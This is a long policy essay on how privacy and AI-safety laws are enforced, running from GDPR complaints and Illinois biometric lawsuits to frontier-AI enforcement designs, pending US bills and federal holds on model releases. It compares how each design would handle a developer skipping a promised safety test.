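| 18 January 2019 | noyb complains in Austria for a user who says Spotify did not give him all his data. The case goes to Sweden, where Spotify has its main establishment. |
| 22 June 2022 | noyb sues the Swedish authority, IMY, for failing to decide. |
| November 2022 | A Stockholm court orders IMY to investigate the complaint. |
| 12 June 2023 | IMY fines Spotify 58 million kronor, about €5 million. |
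| 3 June 2025 | An appeal court upholds the fine. |

The GDPR gave Spotify one month to answer the user's request, but IMY, Sweden's data protection authority, took almost 53 months to decide whether Spotify had answered it properly. Under Swedish law, a party to a case can demand a decision from an authority after six months. When the user demanded one after three years, IMY replied that he was not a party to his own complaint and that it was already investigating Spotify more broadly. The court accepted neither argument, according to EDRi's *GDPR Rights in Sweden*.

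IMY decided the case about seven months after the ruling. According to EDRi's *Spotify gets fine of € 5 Million for GDPR violations*, noyb said it had to sue the authority to get a decision. The timing supports this, although IMY had been investigating for years and might have been close to finishing. The user gained less than the size of the fine suggests. According to the EDPB's *IMY issues an administrative fine against Spotify for shortcomings regarding transparency* (2023), IMY considered the faults minor and based the fine partly on Spotify's turnover and number of users. It upheld two of the three complaints it examined and ordered Spotify to comply with one complainant's request.

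### How far an authority must act on a complaint

Some authorities, including several in Germany, used to treat a complaint as a petition. They had to read it and reply, but they argued that a court could not examine whether the reply was right. The Court of Justice rejected this view in December 2023. National courts must be able to review an authority's binding decisions in full (European Law Blog, 2024). Three weeks before that ruling, Sweden's Supreme Administrative Court had established in *Case no. 6193-22* (2023) that a complainant can appeal when IMY, the Swedish data protection authority, declines to do what the complaint asked.

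The next dispute was whether an authority that finds a breach must punish it. An employee of a German savings bank had looked at a customer's data several times without permission. The bank reported this to the authority, disciplined her and had her confirm in writing that she had not copied the data or passed them on. The authority took no action against the bank, so the customer asked a court to order the authority to fine it.

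The Court of Justice ruled in September 2024 that a complainant has no right to demand a fine. The Council of the EU's *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-768/21 Land Hessen* (2024) reproduces the court's reasoning. An authority has a wide choice of measures, but it must use its powers when this is appropriate, necessary and proportionate to remedy the breach and ensure full enforcement. Exceptionally, it may do nothing, for example if the company had suitable safeguards and, as soon as it learned of the breach, acted to end it and prevent a repeat.

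These rights help only complainants who are prepared to go to court. In August 2024, noyb (2024) alleged that IMY still often forwarded complaints to the company concerned and closed them without investigating. The main change was that IMY now attached an appeal form. A Stockholm court accepted this practice, and noyb appealed.

### Illinois's biometric privacy law

Illinois went much further in 2008 by letting individuals sue under its Biometric Information Privacy Act. Companies need written consent before they collect a fingerprint or face scan. If they don't get it, the person can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, plus lawyers' fees.

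People filed few cases at first. In January 2019, the Illinois Supreme Court held that a person can sue over a violation without having suffered further harm. The case concerned a 14-year-old boy whose thumbprint an amusement park had scanned for a season pass. Lawyers were soon filing hundreds of class actions a year, in which a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone affected.

The best-known case concerned a Facebook feature that suggested names for faces in photos. Facebook raised its offer from $550 million to $650 million after the judge questioned whether the first amount was enough, and he approved the settlement in February 2021. About 1.6 million people claimed a share, worth at least $345 each, and the lawyers received $97.5 million, or 15% of the settlement. Later that year, Facebook switched off face recognition and announced that it would delete more than a billion face templates.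 The company cited wider concerns about the technology, so the lawsuit may have been only one of several reasons.

Texas has a similar law, but only its attorney general can enforce it. The attorney general brought the first case under that law in 2022, against Facebook's parent company, Meta, seven years after private plaintiffs had sued Facebook in Illinois. Meta settled for $1.4 billion in 2024, which was more than the private plaintiffs obtained, but Facebook had switched off the feature before the state sued.

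Private claims also succeeded against Clearview AI, which has not paid its European fines. In 2022 it settled an Illinois lawsuit by agreeing to stop selling access to its face database to most private companies in the United States. Clearview could not afford a large cash payment in a second case, so the settlement a judge approved in 2025 gave the people in its database a 23% stake in the company.

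However, many Illinois claims were against employers whose staff clocked in with a fingerprint, often with no sign that anyone had misused the data. In 2023 the state's supreme court ruled that every scan was a separate violation. White Castle, a restaurant chain, estimated that it could owe 9,500 employees more than $17 billion. The legislature responded in August 2024 by limiting each person to one payment for repeated scans by the same method. For 9,500 employees, the total would be between $9.5 million and $47.5 million, still enough to make most employers ask for consent.

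The amendment fixed the amounts but not how lawyers choose cases. A lawyer whose fee depends on the settlement will look for breaches that are easy to prove and affect many people, whether or not the breaches are dangerous. European courts are similarly concerned about people creating claims on purpose. Reed Smith's *Access denied* describes a man who subscribed to a German company's newsletter and demanded a copy of his data 13 days later. The Court of Justice ruled in March 2026 that a company can refuse an abusive request even if it is the person's first.

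Private lawsuits probably deterred violations of Illinois's law much more than the state would have if it had waited as long as Texas to sue. They worked because every unlawful scan had an identifiable victim, who usually knew about the scan.

### Complaints under the AI laws

The public has no formal way to complain about breaches of the EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models (Articles 53 to 55). The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* is open to everyone but covers only AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, such as a developer's chatbot built on its own model. Even for these systems, the Act requires only that complaints be "taken into account", according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85 Right to Lodge a Complaint with a Market Surveillance Authority*.

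A separate channel does cover Articles 53 to 55, but only companies that build products on another company's model can use it. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* points out that these companies must give their names, and that the developer they accuse can see the file when it defends itself. A small company will hesitate to accuse a supplier its product depends on. It is also more likely to complain about missing technical documentation than about a skipped test for biological risks.

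The AI Office has little duty to answer complaints. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) says the Commission will examine the information, issue a reference number and tell complainants if their complaint is ineligible. It sets no deadline and does not promise a decision. Complainants have stronger rights under EU competition law. The Commission can decline to investigate a suspected cartel because it has other priorities, but it must give the complainant a reasoned decision, which the complainant can challenge in court.

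A campaign group could try suing the Commission under a general EU procedure for institutions that fail to act. It would first have to call on the Commission to act and wait two months. It would probably lose, because it would have to show that the Commission owed a decision to that particular group. The European Ombudsman can criticise the Commission for handling a letter badly but cannot order an investigation.

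California's SB 53 lets only the Attorney General seek civil penalties. An employee can sue over retaliation for reporting a danger, but this claim concerns the employee's treatment, not the danger. Members of the public can report a critical safety incident, as O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025) notes. The state's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public.

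A private plaintiff might instead sue over a breach of SB 53 under the Unfair Competition Law. But private plaintiffs, unlike the Attorney General, must have lost money or property because of the breach, and a developer would argue that SB 53 leaves enforcement to the state.

### Who can sue before anyone is hurt?

To sue in an American federal court, a plaintiff needs a concrete injury. The US Supreme Court applied this rule strictly in a 2021 case about a credit agency that had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible terrorists or criminals. The 1,853 whose reports the agency had sent to other businesses could claim damages, but the other 6,332 could not, because the false mark had stayed in the agency's files. If a developer released a model without the biological test it promised and nothing went wrong, someone suing over a slightly higher risk of a pandemic would have an even weaker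 case.

State courts can be more generous to people who sue, as the Illinois rulings show, but Illinois's fixed payments would not suit a skipped test. The test protects everyone, so everyone would have a claim. At $1,000 each, about 39 million Californians could demand $39 billion for one skipped test. A court order to run the test would make more sense than compensation.

European consumer organisations may already be able to seek such an order. The EU directive on representative actions now covers breaches of the AI Act that "may harm" consumers, and an organisation seeking an order does not have to prove any loss. But the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. A developer would argue that a national court therefore cannot interfere, and the Court of Justice has not settled the question. An action under the directive would also do little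 about a model that the developer uses only internally.

Competitors have the expertise to recognise a missing safeguard and the money to sue over it. But a developer that sues a rival for skipping a test risks having its own tests examined too, so the few leading companies may prefer not to sue each other.

California's law on toxic chemicals, Proposition 65, also lets anyone acting in the public interest sue a company that fails to warn people about a listed chemical. They must first give the authorities 60 days' notice, and they can go ahead only if no public prosecutor has taken up the case. They do not have to show that anyone became ill. Successful plaintiffs keep a quarter of the penalties and can recover their lawyers' fees. Those fees make up most of the money in private settlements.

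An AI law could copy the notice period without the reward. Approved non-profit groups could ask a court to make a developer publish a missing report or run a missing test, and recover only their reasonable costs if they won. The Attorney General could take over the case at any time, so that a badly prepared lawsuit would not undermine a stronger public one. These lawsuits would work mainly for breaches that outsiders can see, because a private group has no inspectors and would struggle to bring a case over hidden test records.

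### A right to demand reasons

A less drastic reform would leave the decision with the authority but require it to explain that decision. Anyone could file a complaint that named the developer, the duty at issue and the evidence. The authority would have, say, 60 days to open an investigation or give its reasons for declining. A court could check whether those reasons were adequate, using a test like the one in the savings bank case.

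The workload should be manageable with so few developers. If the AI Office received 200 such complaints a year and spent two working days on each, it would need about two full-time staff. AI tools could multiply complaints, so the Office should be able to answer duplicates together and reject those without evidence. It would have to be careful about refusing people who complain often. Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg* covers a January 2025 case on "excessive" GDPR complaints, in which the Court of Justice ruled that an authority cannot reject complaints just because one person has filed many, and has to show that the person is abusing the right to complain.

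Prosecutors have good reason to keep some investigations secret, because a company that knows about one may destroy evidence. The law could let the authority reply in confidence, or delay its reply with a judge's permission, and publish its reasons only when it closes the case. If the authority uses a standard phrase such as "not a priority", the law should require it to explain why. Otherwise, complainants might get little more than the kind of letter IMY sends when it closes a case, plus a way to appeal.

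This right would have been useful in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its safety framework, but it could not make California's Attorney General respond. If the Attorney General had declined to act because OpenAI's reading of the framework was correct, a duty to give reasons would have made that decision and its basis public. Other developers would have learned how the state reads such promises, and the legislature could have changed the law if it disagreed.

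## Comparing complete enforcement designs for frontier developers

A legislature that repairs one step of enforcement may gain little if another step still fails, so it has to think about complete designs. Advocates have proposed four main ones for frontier AI:

- Developers publish their own safety frameworks, and the state penalises them afterwards for breaking their promises.
- Government examiners regularly check every large developer against minimum standards.
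- Private bodies oversee developers that volunteer, in return for protection from some lawsuits.
- Developers need the government's permission before they release a model.

A hypothetical case makes the designs easier to compare. A developer with $50 billion in annual sales promises in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons. It skips the test on one model to release it sooner and gains $208 million, as in the earlier penalty example. The model turns out to be harmless, and only a few employees know about the skipped test.

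### Published frameworks with penalties afterwards

The California, New York and Illinois laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) examines, use this design. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a wider consensus around published frameworks and lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

Supporters make the usual argument for flexible duties, that developers know more about testing than officials do. They add that once companies publish their methods, outsiders can compare them and legislators can later make the best ones compulsory.

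Critics object that the state acts too late. California can penalize a company for departing from its framework even if no harm results, so the state could sue the day after a company skipped a test, but someone would first have to tell the state that the test was skipped. The Illinois audits should help from 2028, although a yearly audit might come many months after a model's release.

Audits added to this design will work only if certain prerequisites are in place. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a federal framework that OpenAI proposed, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits. It describes the plan as a list of obligations that actually have to be introduced in order, with prerequisites the plan does not state. For example, an audit duty achieves little until there are qualified auditors and reliable tests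 for them to use.

### Standing examination by the government

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, published a detailed version of this design in August 2026. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would cover developers that have used, or begun to use, at least 10²⁶ operations to train a model and that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would still write their own safety frameworks, but a federal regulator would set minimum standards for them. The standards would cover five areas:

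- chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons
- cyberattacks
- the automation of AI research
- harmful manipulation
- AI systems that act against their developers' intentions or escape their control.

The regulator would revise the standards on a fixed cycle. It could change the technical requirements as safety methods improved, but it could not accept a lower margin of safety than before.

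Government examiners would check whether a developer follows its own framework (compliance assurance) and whether that framework meets the federal minimum (adequacy assurance). A developer that promised very little and kept its word would pass the first check but fail the second. ARI would let private verifiers help with compliance checks but would never delegate adequacy checks, because adequacy judgements also influence the next set of standards.

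ARI doubts that enough good verifiers exist today, so it would involve them in three phases:

1. The government conducts every examination.
2. The government and one accredited verifier both examine the developer in each risk area. The developer chooses the verifier.
3. Two verifiers examine each area. The developer chooses one and the government assigns the other.

An area could move beyond the first phase only after an official, such as the Secretary of Commerce, certified that enough accredited verifiers existed. ARI accepts that this may never happen. Even in the third phase, the government would do a share of the examinations in every area so that its staff could still check the verifiers' work.

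The blueprint also includes an emergency power to halt a model's development, internal use or release. Senior officials could issue an order that took effect immediately but lapsed after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If it did, the order would stay in force while the court considered the request, up to a fixed limit. The court could uphold the order only with substantial evidence of severe harm that was already happening or imminent.

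The main objection to standing examination is that examiners may grow too close to the few companies they visit. ARI's model is the Federal Reserve's supervision of large banks, which has a mixed record. The Federal Reserve's own review found that Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it failed in March 2023, about three times as many as similar banks. The examiners had found many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

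ARI's model for supervising the verifiers is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of listed American companies. Board employees leaked confidential inspection plans to former colleagues who had joined the accounting firm KPMG. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019 over this and other misconduct.

ARI responds with several safeguards. It would rotate the examination teams and verifiers, and restrict moves between them and the developers. Developers would pay their fees into a fund that the regulator controls. If two examinations of the same developer reached very different results, the regulator would investigate why. ARI would also limit how much of a verifier's revenue could come from one developer, but this may be difficult in such a small market. A verifier that earned all its revenue equally from five developers would get 20% from each, which would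 exceed a 10% cap.

These safeguards address favouritism better than delay, which was the larger problem at Silicon Valley Bank. A fixed deadline for correcting each fault, with an automatic penalty for missing it, would leave less to the examiners' judgement. ARI does not specify the size of its penalties, so nobody can yet calculate whether they would outweigh the gain from breaking the rules.

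The EU's AI Office is about halfway between this design and published frameworks, because the AI Act allows it to examine developers but does not require it to do so on a schedule.

### Private oversight that developers can choose

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that a central regulator could adapt quickly enough. He would let the government authorise several private bodies, each with its own standards and ways of checking them, and developers could choose whether to join one. If the body certified that a developer met a heightened standard of care, the developer would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for compensation) over its customers' misuse of its models. For example, if a criminal used a certified developer's model to attack a hospital, the hospital normally could not win compensation from the developer.

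Ball proposes supervising companies instead of individual models, because developers update their models almost every week and a threshold based on today's frontier soon covers ordinary products. A private body could examine all of a company's models, including internal ones, and how the company makes decisions. It could also help rivals share safety research, which they might otherwise avoid for fear of breaking competition law.

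Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed a similar but compulsory design in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the required outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them, and companies would have to buy the services of one. Competition would reward regulators that found cheaper ways to achieve those outcomes. A developer could choose its regulator but, unlike under Ball's plan, could not go without one.

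Private bodies could compete by being lenient, as the auditors in Gujarat did when factories chose and paid them. Ball proposes that the government oversee these bodies and have the power to revoke the licence of any that ignores breaches. Developers would also have more reason to avoid a lenient body if every developer it had certified lost legal protection when the body lost its licence.

The government would still need a way to tell whether a private regulator was too lenient. It couldn't do this by counting disasters, because they could be too rare. If each of five developers had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, the first would take about 200 years on average, so a careless regulator could look successful for decades. Officials would have to repeat some of the regulator's tests themselves, which requires much of the government expertise that private oversight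 was supposed to make less necessary.

ARI and Ball disagree most sharply about lawsuits. Ball offers developers legal protection to attract them to a voluntary scheme. Under ARI's blueprint, a developer can still be sued after passing an examination. If a certified developer made a serious mistake that its private body missed, victims of misuse might not be compensated under Ball's plan, but they could still sue under ARI's.

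### Permission before release

Under licensing, a developer has to show that it met the conditions before it can earn anything from the model, so the authority does not have to discover a breach and take back the profit afterward, as it usually would.

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues argued that governments needed three things: a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that officials could see what developers were building, and a way to make developers comply. Their options for securing compliance included licensing and giving a supervisory authority the power to punish breaches.

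A US Senate bill from 2024 came close to this. The Office of Sen. Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* compares the bill's evaluations before release to government reviews of foreign takeovers of American companies. A new office would have had 90 days to review a model's safeguards, with a "presumption of approval", according to FedScoop. Violators could have gone to prison for up to ten years.

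The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would instead create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers could not release a powerful model without taking part, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. But a developer can take part in testing without passing, so a licensing law also has to specify which results would stop a release.

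Opponents of licensing object to the delay. If each month of waiting cost the developer in the example 5% of a month's revenue, a 90-day review would cost about $625 million per model, three times what the company gained by skipping its test. Large companies could afford this more easily than a newcomer that had to pay its staff for three months before it could sell anything, so licensing might protect the companies that already lead the market.

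Supporters can reply that the law would apply only to the most expensive models, whose developers are seldom small. Officials could also follow the tests during development, leaving little to check at the end. Ball's idea of supervising companies would also help, because a company with a good record could release minor updates without a new review.

A presumption of approval limits delay, but an overloaded office might let the 90 days run out, and the application would be approved by default. The law could start the 90 days only once the developer has submitted every required test result. A missing result would then delay the developer instead of using up the office's time.

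### Bills before Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the frontier AI safety bills described here. Most of the current bills combine parts of the four designs.

Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September. The act would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce to evaluate risks and set enforceable standards, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). Penalties could reach $250,000 per violation per day. A board with its own standards would move the United States towards ARI's design. Schatz told Grube (2026), in *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*, that Congress should act before something "horrifying" happens.

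Another Warner bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. The NSA could recommend changes, but the developer would not have to adopt them or get the agency's approval, as King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* points out. A developer that gave the NSA access could skip a promised test without breaking this law.

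The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July, is closer to the state laws. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes a public register of developers, a report with each new model and mandatory incident reporting. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, notes that three of the bill's four definitions of a critical safety incident require no harm, so the bill avoids much of the problem with SB 53's wording. A federal watchdog would also report every year on whether auditors were still independent of the industry.

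| Bill | Main check on a new model | Daily penalty | Days until one violation costs $208 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act | Standards set by a federal board | Up to $250,000 | 832 |
| Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act | 21 days of access for the NSA | At least $100,000 | 2,080 at the minimum rate |
| FRONTIER Act | Published report and outside verifiers | Up to $1 million | 208 |
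| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Government testing programme | At least $1 million | 208 at the minimum rate |

Daily penalties may not take back the profit from a short breach. If the developer in the example ran the missing test after 30 days, it would owe at most $7.5 million for one violation at the Schatz-Warner rate and $30 million at the FRONTIER Act's. Warner's NSA bill is even more lenient, because the Attorney General would have to give the developer seven days to withdraw the model and provide access to it before suing. A developer could release a model without providing the required access, keep what it earned before the government noticed, and then avoid the penalty by complying.

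Senators from both parties were also negotiating a broader law in September. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that they were considering a "duty of care" and letting the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that the draft would let the federal government block unsafe models but would override state AI laws. This could weaken enforcement if the federal government then did nothing, because California's Attorney General could no longer enforce SB 53.

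ARI (2026) and allied groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, wrote to the Senate's leaders to oppose such a trade. They asked for government-set standards, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. Industry groups worry more about the audits. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about one bill's "aggressive auditing regime".

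Other proposals focus on stopping dangerous models. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to slow down or shut off their most advanced systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Representative Ro Khanna has called for certifying new models, Semafor reported. Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further, permanently banning superintelligence and creating a cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026).

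### Federal holds without published criteria

The US government has already restricted frontier models without any of these laws. ARI's blueprint claims that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". A letter from Warner and four other Democratic senators describes two episodes from June 2026.

On 12 June the Department of Commerce used its export control powers to order Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models worldwide. The government cited an undisclosed security concern, which it later described as a narrow way around the models' safeguards. It let some trusted partners use Mythos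 5 again on 26 June and lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026).

In the other episode, OpenAI limited public access to its new model GPT-5.6 on 26 June after discussions with the administration. The senators do not say whether officials demanded the limit or OpenAI offered it.

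The letter therefore supports ARI's complaint about unspecified criteria better than its claim that the government regularly prevents releases. Commerce suspended two models already in use, and OpenAI restricted a launch without cancelling it. The senators oppose the administration politically but accept that it may have been responding to real dangers. They mainly object that companies and customers cannot predict what will lead to a restriction or find out how to challenge one.

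These episodes show how quickly a government can act when it does not need to prove a breach. Anthropic's models were offline within hours, while Ireland took 32 months to decide the WhatsApp case. But other developers could learn little from the order about which safeguards they needed, because the government had not published a standard. An administration with this much freedom could also spare a company it favoured, and outsiders would struggle to tell.

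Under ARI's emergency power, the order of 12 June would instead have lapsed on 15 June unless the government had gone to court. A judge would then have wanted substantial evidence of imminent severe harm, which a narrow flaw in the safeguards might not have provided. The president's executive order created a voluntary system for reviewing models before release, but that system does not settle these questions either. The senators asked the administration to explain its criteria, its legal authority and how a company can appeal.

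### One skipped test under four designs

The table assumes that each design works roughly as its advocates intend. It uses California's law for published frameworks and assumes that, under licensing, the law makes the biological test a condition of release.

| | Published framework | Standing examination | Opt-in private oversight | Licence before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who learns of the skipped test** | The Attorney General, if an employee speaks up or a reader notices a missing result | Government examiners, because they inspect test records | The private body, if the developer has joined one | The licensing office, because the application lacks a result |
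| **When** | Perhaps never | At the next examination, which may come before or after release | At the body's next check | Before release |
| **What someone must prove** | The framework promised this test for this model, and the company did not run it | The same facts, but examiners can see the records | The developer fell below the body's own standard | The developer must prove that it ran the test |
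| **Sanction** | Up to $1 million per violation, through a court | A penalty set by law, and a halt if the framework makes the test a condition of release | Loss of certification and legal protection | No release until the developer runs the test |
| **Where the process can stop** | Nobody tells the state, the wording is unclear, or the state does not sue | Examiners miss the gap or hesitate to report it | The developer never joins, leaves, or finds a more lenient body | The result is forged, or approval comes automatically after a deadline |

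Licensing handles this case best because the company gains nothing until it has run the test. The authority does not need to find a whistleblower, calculate a fine, or prove that the model was dangerous, which would be hard if the model turned out to be harmless.

Standing examination could do almost as well if examiners arrived before the release. ARI wants examinations at critical points in development and deployment, but does not fix the dates. If examiners came a month after the release, the company would already have its profit, and enforcement would depend on the penalty. ARI's emergency order would probably not help, because a missing test alone is not substantial evidence of imminent severe harm. The blueprint's requirement that frameworks state the conditions for stopping development or deployment is more useful. If the federal minimum standards made a missing test one of those conditions,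 the company would have to wait, as under a licence.

Opt-in oversight depends on how much the company values its legal protection. Suppose it sees a 1% chance each year of owing $5 billion over its customers' misuse. The protection is then worth about $50 million a year, and the company would have to lose it for more than four years before the cost exceeded the $208 million gain. Losing the certificate would matter more if insurers or business customers required it. But a company that expected few lawsuits might never join.

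Published frameworks do worst here, because the state has no routine reason to ask for the test record and the maximum penalty is a tiny fraction of the gain. An annual audit would make detection more likely but wouldn't change the penalty.

A licensing law needs inspectors too, because the company could forge its test results. If it invented a result, a licensing office that checked only the paperwork would approve the release. Examiners or private auditors might catch the forgery if they repeated some of the tests without warning. The need for inspectors makes licensing more like the other designs, and its advantage over standing examination is smaller than the table suggests.

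The ranking also changes if the company never releases the model and uses it only to help its own engineers. A licence required only for release, as in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, would not cover the skipped test. ARI's blueprint explicitly covers internal use, and Ball's private bodies could examine all of a member's models. California's law covers internal use too, but the state would still depend on an employee to report the breach. To stop a company from using an untested model internally, a licensing law would need to require permission earlier, such as when the company first connects the model to its own code and computers.
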